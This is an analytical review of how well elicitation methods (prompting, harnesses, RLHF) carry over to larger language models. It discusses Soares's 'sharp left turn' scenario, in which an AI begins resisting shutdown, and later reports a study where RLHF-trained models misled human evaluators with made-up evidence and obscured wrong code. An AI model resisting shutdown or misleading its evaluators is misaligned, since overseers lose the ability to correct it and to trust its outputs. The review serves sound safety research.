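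Steinhardt's second example is more relevant to elicitation. From about 2016, researchers found that pretrained networks needed fewer labelled examples to learn a new task, and that more and better pretraining data reduced the number further. GPT-3, which could learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, fits this trend. Steinhardt expects the trend to continue until models need only a handful of examples for almost any task. Bringing out an ability would then take less human work in a larger model, which would meet Cotra's requirement.

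The third example is more of a judgement. Steinhardt rated how networks behave in situations their training did not cover, on a scale from 0 (random) to 10 (exactly what the developers intended). He gave them about 8, as long as the training data are diverse and the network is already accurate on them. A network trained on American street scenes may misread a French sign, but it will usually ignore the text or take the sign for a similar American one. He concluded that a skilled network has only a few plausible ways to generalise, so a little information is enough to select the right one. Three yes-or-no facts can identify the right one among eight equally plausible ways, and about ten can do so among a thousand.

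But the direct translator and the human simulator are both plausible generalisations, and no number of labels on cases that people understand will distinguish them. Steinhardt recognised this difficulty and hoped that better tools for looking inside models would supply the missing information. He also conceded that measurements would not help against a deceptive system much smarter than people, and thought that developers had to avoid creating one.

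He turned to biology for an example with a longer record. In the last century, a group of scientists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some biologists thought these viruses were too simple to reveal much about other organisms. The group's work led to many of the founding discoveries of molecular biology. A commenter objected that those scientists already knew a good deal about humans and could tell which results might carry over, whereas aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two.

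### Pope's case for continuity

Quintin Pope makes a similar argument about methods themselves in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He lists eleven ambitious ways researchers have tried to make AI systems more capable, such as letting networks modify their own parameters or using simulated evolution to design them. Most do not work very well, and he says the ones that do are usually compatible with existing alignment techniques. For example, he expects RLHF to work on a network designed by simulated evolution, perhaps after some adjustment. He calls such adjustments "ordinary engineering challenges" and expects future advances to follow the same pattern. By this argument, researchers who apply an old method to a new model should find that it works after modest changes, and the retuning needed shouldn't rise steeply from one model to the next.

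Pope also gives reasons to think that AI systems will resemble people. Most of their training data is human text, and only a few kinds of learning process seem to work well, so he expects different models to form similar internal representations. He cites one study in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and another in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. If larger models also learn human concepts more accurately, it should be easier to find concepts such as "correct diagnosis" in them and to steer them towards correct diagnoses.

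His evidence for this is indirect, because two networks can resemble each other without resembling people, and neither study tested whether human concepts become clearer with size. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might become less comprehensible as they reached and passed human ability. Yudkowsky believed GPT-3's thinking was probably already alien to ours. Whether larger models are easier to understand may depend on the range of sizes. A model that learns medicine as well as a doctor may have something that corresponds to each of the doctor's categories, while a model that learns it better may divide up illnesses differently.

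Pope says that how easily a behaviour can be instilled roughly depends on how much data demonstrates it. This suggests that it will be harder to get a model to give better medical advice than any doctor's, which no data demonstrates, than advice at the level of an ordinary doctor, which has many examples.

Researchers could test the claim about concepts by counting how many labelled examples or trained parameters it takes to recover a fixed share of the elicitation gap as models get larger. If Pope is right, the number should fall. If it falls until models reach the level of human experts and then rises, both sides would be partly right.

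### The sharp left turn

Pope was arguing against a view held at MIRI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that some AI system will eventually start working very well far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the good behaviour people trained into the system to be lost when it happens.

His first premise is that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that starts to learn them will improve in every field at once. The second is that nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards what people want. The third is that restrictions will tend to hinder a highly capable system, because being shut down, for example, would prevent it from achieving almost any aim. He concludes that abilities will generalise further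 than trained good behaviour.

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains a system in many video games. The company teaches the system to let designated characters remove it from a game, and finds that it answers moral questions as well as any others. OpenMind decides that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly, and it begins to resist being shut down. If the same happened with elicitation, a method would stop working just when a model had the most abilities to draw out. The model would still have its medical knowledge, but its training would no longer make it share that knowledge honestly.

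Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and people evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept enjoying food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Pope replies that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, not what people went on to value. He adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them desire it. Training, he argues, adjusts a model's thinking directly, and a model trained on human text will have some concept of human values during training. He compares evolution's task to getting a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its body at take-off. In a later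 post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he rejected using human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI capabilities. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that an episode can still be a useful comparison after it has been explained, and that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases.

Pope's reply weakens the precedent but does less to answer Soares's second premise, which doesn't depend on evolution. Pope's record of continuity comes from systems that had not taken any such turn, so both he and Soares would have expected it. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky predicted that a fast increase in capability could break many of the conditions alignment methods depend on at once, even after a long period without problems.

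This makes Soares's view hard to test. Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expected has already appeared, and that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet say which thresholds. If several unrelated methods failed together on one successor whose abilities had jumped, that would be strong evidence for his view. Continued success would favour Pope's, but mostly for models like those already tested.

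*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems and how much the systems will act on their own, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith disputes one of the book's central arguments and thinks there is a path to controlling AI systems' motivations and options well enough to use the systems' work.

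### Is the worst case likely?

Several of the arguments for failure depend on what a model does when more than one rule fits its training data. In her 2021 exchange with MIRI, Cotra pointed out that much theoretical work assumes the model will learn whichever of these rules is worst for people. This may turn out to be right, but it has not been established. Yudkowsky replied that the assumption fairly described all experience with machine learning so far, at least where people had hoped a model would learn the concept they had in mind. Cotra said that many researchers disagreed and could point to cases where networks had generalised much as people do. She did not find those cases very convincing, and said she was uncertain.

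Later that year she co-wrote the ARC report, which plans for the worst case in order to find methods that would always work. Planning for the worst case doesn't require believing that it is probable, so the report should not be read as a prediction that it will happen.

Researchers can train many models of each size on data that fit both an intended rule and a bad one, then count how many learn the bad rule. If the share falls from 30% to 5% as models grow, size is helping, though planning for the worst case is still prudent. If it rises from 5% to 30%, methods that work on small models will need more human effort on large ones, or will stop working.

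## Did prompting methods found on GPT-3 keep working on later models?

Of these methods, prompting has the longest record. Researchers found its main techniques on GPT-3 and other models of its generation, and have kept testing them on later models. Until about 2022, larger models usually gained more from the same prompt, which seemed to fit the continuity that Steinhardt and Pope expect. On later models, the gains often shrank, and some prompts that had once helped lowered scores.

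### Gains that grew with size

The few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper generally gave each example question with its answer, without the working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) used prompts containing a handful of problems solved step by step, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This is *chain-of-thought prompting*. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so it may be unable to solve a problem with several stages in the single token that begins an answer. If it writes the stages down, it can work on them one at a time and refer back to its earlier results.

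Prompting models to write out intermediate steps helped the larger models but not the smallest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that mostly take two to eight steps, it raised the score of the largest version of Google's PaLM model (540 billion parameters) from 18% to 57%. The 62-billion version rose from 10% to 30%, while the 8-billion version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. A team with only the smallest PaLM would have discarded the method, so it is an example of Garrabrant's case of something that fails on weak systems and works on strong ones.

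*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) removed the examples and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question. With this change, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions went from 10% to 41% accuracy on GSM8K. The sentence contains no mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. Writing it takes almost no human effort and no understanding of the subject. As with Wei and colleagues' prompts, small models gained little.

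Wang and colleagues (2022) built on this with majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they had the model solve each problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common final answer. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, a majority of 5 attempts will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, a majority of 25 will be right about 15% of the time. On GSM8K, voting added about 3 points for a model with 20 billion parameters, 11 for one with 137 billion and 18 for the largest PaLM, although the three models came from different families.

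Voting needs answers that a computer can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It has no obvious way to pick a majority from forty paragraphs of advice about a headache. But computers do the extra work, so all these methods need little human labour. None of the papers fine-tuned the same models to estimate the upper limit of their ability, so they don't show how much of that ability the prompts drew out.

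### Smaller gains, and some losses

By 2025, telling a model to think step by step was standard advice. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was still worth the time. They used 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model every question 25 times under each of three conditions: an instruction to answer directly without explanation, an instruction to think step by step, and no instruction.

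Five of the eight models had no built-in reasoning. Compared with the direct instruction, the step-by-step instruction raised the average score by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. The step-by-step requests took 35–600% longer, or 5 to 15 seconds.

The average doesn't show that some models became less reliable on questions they could already answer. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. That number rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model can improve on average and still lose perfect scores. If, hypothetically, step-by-step answers took a hard question from 5 correct attempts to 15 and an easy one from 25 to 24, the average would rise from 60% to 78%, but the model would no longer have a question it always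 got right. Voting would still give the right answer to the easy question, which is one reason it works well with step-by-step prompting.

The three reasoning models gained much less. The instruction raised scores by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered them by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini answered correctly on every attempt also fell by 13.1%. Answers took 20–80% (10 to 20 seconds) longer.

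Even the larger gains depend on the baseline. GPT-3 tended to answer straight away, so the baseline for Kojima and colleagues was the model's ordinary behaviour. In the Wharton test, many of the models wrote out some steps without any instruction. The 13.5% gain therefore largely reflects how much worse a model does when it is told not to explain its answer, and someone who simply asks a question would gain less by adding the step-by-step prompt.

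*Playing Pretend* (2025), a later Wharton report, tested another technique, telling the model that it is an expert. On hard multiple-choice questions, expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, and personas such as a layperson or a small child often lowered it. Cotra described GPT-3 as playing an improv game, which suggests that casting it as a physician would help a lot. Later models may benefit less from an expert persona because developers have trained them to answer as a knowledgeable assistant by default.

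An elaborate prompt that helps earlier models can do worse than a plain one on a later model. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared a plain step-by-step prompt with a stricter one, called Sculpting, on three OpenAI models. Sculpting told the model that it was a pure mathematical reasoning engine, allowed it only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and forbade outside common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, gpt-4o-mini got 86 right from the question alone, 91 with the plain prompt and 93 with Sculpting, while gpt-4o got 88, 93 and 97. On gpt-5, tested on 1,317 problems, Sculpting scored 94.00%, below the plain prompt's 96.36%.

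The rules helped gpt-4o with a problem in which a woman has invited 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With the plain prompt, gpt-4o first reduced the guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, giving 9 bags instead of 12. Sculpting made it take "per invited guest" literally. According to Khan, the same rules made gpt-5 too literal, so it misread problems it would otherwise have understood.

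The evidence for Sculpting's loss on gpt-5 is stronger than the evidence for its lead on gpt-4o. On gpt-4o, Sculpting solved four problems that the plain prompt got wrong, and the plain prompt solved none that Sculpting got wrong. If the prompts were equally good, all four problems would favor the same prompt one time in eight. Khan's scoring program also looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only Sculpting required, and this may have spared Sculpting a few scoring errors. On gpt-5, Sculpting gave about 79 wrong answers and the plain prompt 48, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. It is less clear which model this was, because Khan lists it as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

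Few-shot examples have also stopped helping some reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the examples consistently lowered the performance of R1, which it had trained to reason at length. It advised users to describe the problem and the output format they wanted, without giving examples.

These methods sometimes fail because they suit a task badly, not because models have outgrown them. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used nine tests in which a model must work out a rule from a few example inputs and outputs, then apply it to a new input. Across 16 models, answering directly beat chain-of-thought prompting by 5.1 points on average. The disadvantage was greater for small models, and on the largest ones, such as GPT-4o, step-by-step answers occasionally did as well as direct ones.

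Some recent models still gain a great deal from step-by-step prompts. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested spatial reasoning on written descriptions of household scenes. One level of the test requires the model to change viewpoint, such as working out what would be on a person's left after a turn. On this level, a step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 points but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, by 16. On another level, such prompts caused most of the open models to break the strict output format. The experiment compared only direct and step-by-step prompts and did not test built-in long reasoning, so the 32-point gain does not show how much the prompt would help a model that was already reasoning.

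### The medical case

Cotra's example was health advice, and prompting also improved GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. Nori and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft, combined the methods above into one procedure, Medprompt, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* For each exam question, a program searched a bank of questions with known answers for the most similar ones and put them in the prompt as examples. Each example included reasoning written by GPT-4, which worked better than reasoning written by medical experts. GPT-4 then answered the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer was used. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, from about 82% to 90%, above the scores of models tuned for medicine.

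Medprompt comes close to what Cotra asked for. No doctor had to write reasoning or judge the answers, and the same method worked on exams in other subjects. But it depended on a bank of questions with known answers.

A year later the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). With a plain prompt it scored 96% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with the whole Medprompt procedure. Adding examples lowered its performance. The two parts of Medprompt that guided how the model answered had thus lost most of their use. Voting, which averages out the model's mistakes, could still help, but it required considerable computing.

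A score of 96% on MedQA leaves little room for improvement, and researchers have turned to tests that look more like a consultation. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) consists of 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by physicians. At its release, GPT-4o scored 32% and the reasoning model o3 scored 60%. Both models answered without a Medprompt-style procedure, and their scores left far more room than on MedQA for a better prompt to show an improvement.

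Patients may not get good advice from a model that scores well on written cases. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of a medical situation and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

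| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some failed to pick out a correct suggestion from the several they received. As in the Harvard experiment with GPT-3, the models alone were much better at diagnosis than at triage.

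Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor voting would close this gap. If a patient doesn't mention that a headache began suddenly, forty careful answers will all lack that fact. The model would have to ask about it, then state its main conclusion clearly enough for the patient to act on. The trial used models from 2024, so later ones may do better, but it shows that an exam score obtained with a good prompt can be a poor estimate of what an ordinary user will get from a model.

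### Why the gains shrank

There are three possible explanations for why a prompting method stops helping on later models, and they have different consequences for elicitation. Training may have taught the model to do by default what the prompt used to bring about. The test may have become too easy for the model to show an improvement. Or the prompt may interfere with behaviour that the developers trained into the model.

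If training has taught a model to use a technique unprompted, forbidding the technique should lower the score, and asking for it should make little difference. The Wharton results broadly fit this, since models without built-in reasoning did worse when told not to explain, and many reasoned step by step without being asked. The 32-point gain on the spatial test also fits if DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not using its built-in reasoning, as seems likely, because the prompt would then have made up for the missing reasoning. Running one model with its reasoning on and off, with and without the prompt, would test this explanation. If it is right, the prompt should raise the score only when the reasoning is off.

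When a model already scores near the maximum, even an effective prompt can add only a few points. A prompt that removes half of a model's errors adds 20 points if the model starts at 60%, but only 2 if it starts at 96%. The share of errors removed is therefore a better measure. In Khan's samples, the plain prompt removed 5 of 14 errors on gpt-4o-mini and 5 of 12 on gpt-4o, so its effect was about as strong on the better model. Scores on GSM8K and MedQA are now so close to the maximum that a small gain on either is little evidence of how well a method works. But a lack of headroom can't explain why scores fell for gpt-5 with Sculpting, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step prompts, and for R1 and o1-preview with examples.

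Those falls point to interference, and Zheng and colleagues separated two forms of it on their pattern tasks. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets, or count down from a number, between seeing the examples and giving the answer. Scores generally dropped as the recitation got longer, so distance from the examples lowers scores by itself. When the researchers moved the model's reasoning before the examples, scores recovered substantially, but not to the level of direct answers. On two of the tests, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the problem, so the reasoning itself was misleading them.

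The attempt to state the rule was mostly what misled the models. They were worse at working out a rule than at applying one they had been given. On one test they both found and correctly applied the rule in only 5.3% of cases, yet chain-of-thought prompting gave the right answer in 16.7%. The model had evidently picked up something from the examples that it could use but not put into words. An elicitation method that asks a model to explain itself may therefore miss such knowledge or even interfere with it.

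These experiments concern ordinary models, so they don't prove that the same mechanism explains how examples affect R1. An example in a prompt might lead a reasoning model to copy its short, tidy style instead of producing the long reasoning it was trained to write. Comparing examples that contain long reasoning with examples that contain only answers would test this.

Absorption is the most encouraging of the three for anyone who hopes to bring out hidden abilities in larger models, because the method still works and developers have made it permanent. But they have done so largely where a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 to reason mainly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The better exam results in medicine suggest that careful reasoning carries over to other subjects, but they don't show that it brings out knowledge when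 nobody can check the answer.

### Harnesses

A *harness* is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and context during a task. Like a prompt, it can change a score without changing the model. Harnesses have become more important as models take on tasks that take hundreds of actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, offers an unusually clear comparison. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

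In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports the model's results on two harnesses that used the same games but differed in how much information the model could retain. The model's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry its written notes from one request to the next, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning between requests and used *compaction*, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. Neither harness gave the model information about the rules of a game, so the extra 37 points count as elicitation in the sense used here.

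With the adapter, the amount of reasoning at each step made little difference to Astra's score. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none and between 98% and 99.9% at every other setting. On the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning level, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was more than three and a half times as fast. A step-by-step prompt, by contrast, makes a reasoning model slower for little or no gain.

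OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a larger difference.

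OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT runs them the same way. On this account, a harness that removes that reasoning interferes with the model by putting it in conditions it was not trained for, much as unwanted examples may do to R1. The adapter helps mostly by keeping the reasoning, and adds little else. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two positions are compatible, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter comes closer to showing the most that one model can do.

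Scores from different harnesses can't be meaningfully compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Results* page, with scores up to late November 2026, lists both models in one column without naming the harness.

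With later models, the gap narrows in some cases. The Standard scores for the last three models below come from a short news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's page, where the listed score is presumably the one with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
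| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

Between the two OpenAI models, the difference shrank by 7.5 points. The adapter had no room left to improve, so any rise in the Standard score had to shrink the difference. Even so, the change looks like the early stage of what happened to chain-of-thought prompting. Part of the rise may have come from better note-taking, since a model that writes better notes needs less help from a harness that stores information for it. ARC Prize had already described GPT-6 Astra's notes as precise and compact. A longer and harder set of games would show whether the adapter's advantage is disappearing or only looks smaller because its score has reached the top of the scale.

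The adapter takes little human effort, since OpenAI's version amounts to two settings. But it requires knowing how the developer trained the model, which an outside evaluator may not know.

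## Did training on human judgements keep working as models grew?

The best prompts changed with almost every generation of models. RLHF seemed likely to last longer because people only had to choose the better of two answers. On ordinary requests, the same training method worked on models from about one billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and it did less damage to the larger ones. The evidence is much weaker for the case Cotra cared about, in which the judges know less than the model.

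### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually begin with a model that they have already fine-tuned on answers written by people, and have people compare its answers to the same request. The model that learns to predict their choices is the *reward model*, a language model altered to output a number instead of text. If it gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

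P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices. The model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers, called the *policy*, so that its answers score higher. The reward model learned from ordinary answers, and its scores become unreliable on strange ones. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

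training signal = reward model's score − λ × drift

Drift here is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. If the trained model writes only the kind of answer that the original wrote one time in a hundred, the drift is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. A larger λ keeps the trained model closer to the original.

A choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information, so 65,000 choices contain at most about 8 kilobytes, or three pages of text. That is far too little to teach a model medicine. Most of what training on human judgements achieves should count as elicitation by the measure Donoway and colleagues proposed.

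### Early results at different sizes

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to summaries written by humans 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

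*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method to requests from OpenAI's customers, producing models called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. A good prompt could therefore provide some of the training's benefit, though less than half.

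Training the larger models took no more human work. The same human data was used to train versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and a single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of all three. That meets Cotra's condition about labour, at least for requests that an ordinary contractor can judge. It doesn't show what share of GPT-3's ability the training recovered, because a fine-tuned model's score can serve as a ceiling on a test, but preference rates have no comparable ceiling.

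Training a model to please people might also make it worse at other things, which researchers call an *alignment tax*. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic examined how the tax depends on model size. Askell and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), gave models a long prompt showing a helpful and honest assistant, and also trained models to behave as if the prompt were always there. The benefits increased with size, and the large models' other abilities did not suffer.

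Bai and colleagues (2022) found a sharper contrast between small and large models after full RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better on language tests when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before when it contained several. The training made the large models do by default what they could already do with examples, as one would expect if it had drawn out an existing ability.

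Much of the recipe is still in use in 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the later stages of training still typically involve a learned stand-in for users' preferences. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rewards now come from automated functions and language models acting as judges, as well as from human raters. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a computer can supply the reward wherever it can check the answer, but rewards for health advice still depend on somebody's judgement.

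### Pushing the reward model too far

A reward model only approximates the judges it learned from, and training hard enough against it will produce answers on which the two disagree. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.

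The researchers then optimised a policy against one of the small reward models and had the gold model score the results. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This is called *over-optimisation*. For example, a reward model may have learned to favour longer answers because they were better among the answers it was trained on, and the policy then learns to write answers longer than readers want.

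Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score. They write d for the square root of the drift. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, and the gold score follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

while for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast the score rises at the start, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model. The table gives an example for best-of-n with invented values, keeping α at 1.

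| Answers to choose from | Drift | d | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

With the weaker reward model, choosing from 22,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 150, but having more answers still helps with the better model. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

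Larger reward models held up better. The researchers trained each one on the same 90,000 comparisons, and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters rose. Extra computing power thus gave some of the benefit that more labelling might have given, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance at any size.

The experiments with policy size are the most direct test of whether the method scales. Garrabrant's argument suggests that a stronger policy should exploit a fixed reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and did not find this. The larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same drift, and the gap between the fixed reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both policies. The larger policy did gain less, because it started from a higher score. These results are reassuring,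 but they cover only two sizes, one five times the other. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves may no longer hold once policies can.

In these experiments, the penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given drift, though this result may depend on the settings. Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more useful. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total change into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay constant. But every round takes more human work.

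Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the possible improvement grows roughly as

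√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift that the developers allow. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If developers allow too little drift, they waste some of their data, and if they allow too much, they risk over-optimisation. The researchers derived the rule from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent random draw. They then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, from which reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned, and it fitted closely.

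Because of the logarithm, further improvement requires paying for many more labels. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M from 2.6 to 3.7, so a thousand times as much labelling yields about 40% more improvement. Aouad and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion parameters, however, so their rule doesn't show whether a larger policy would need more comparisons to reach the same share of its ceiling.

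In all these experiments, the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, because a person may choose an answer that only appears good. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### When the judges cannot tell

Language models may learn the same trick. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

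After RLHF, people approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

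The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code for the question task and found that it cut the texts, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. They estimate that in 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the text at all. On the programming task, the code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

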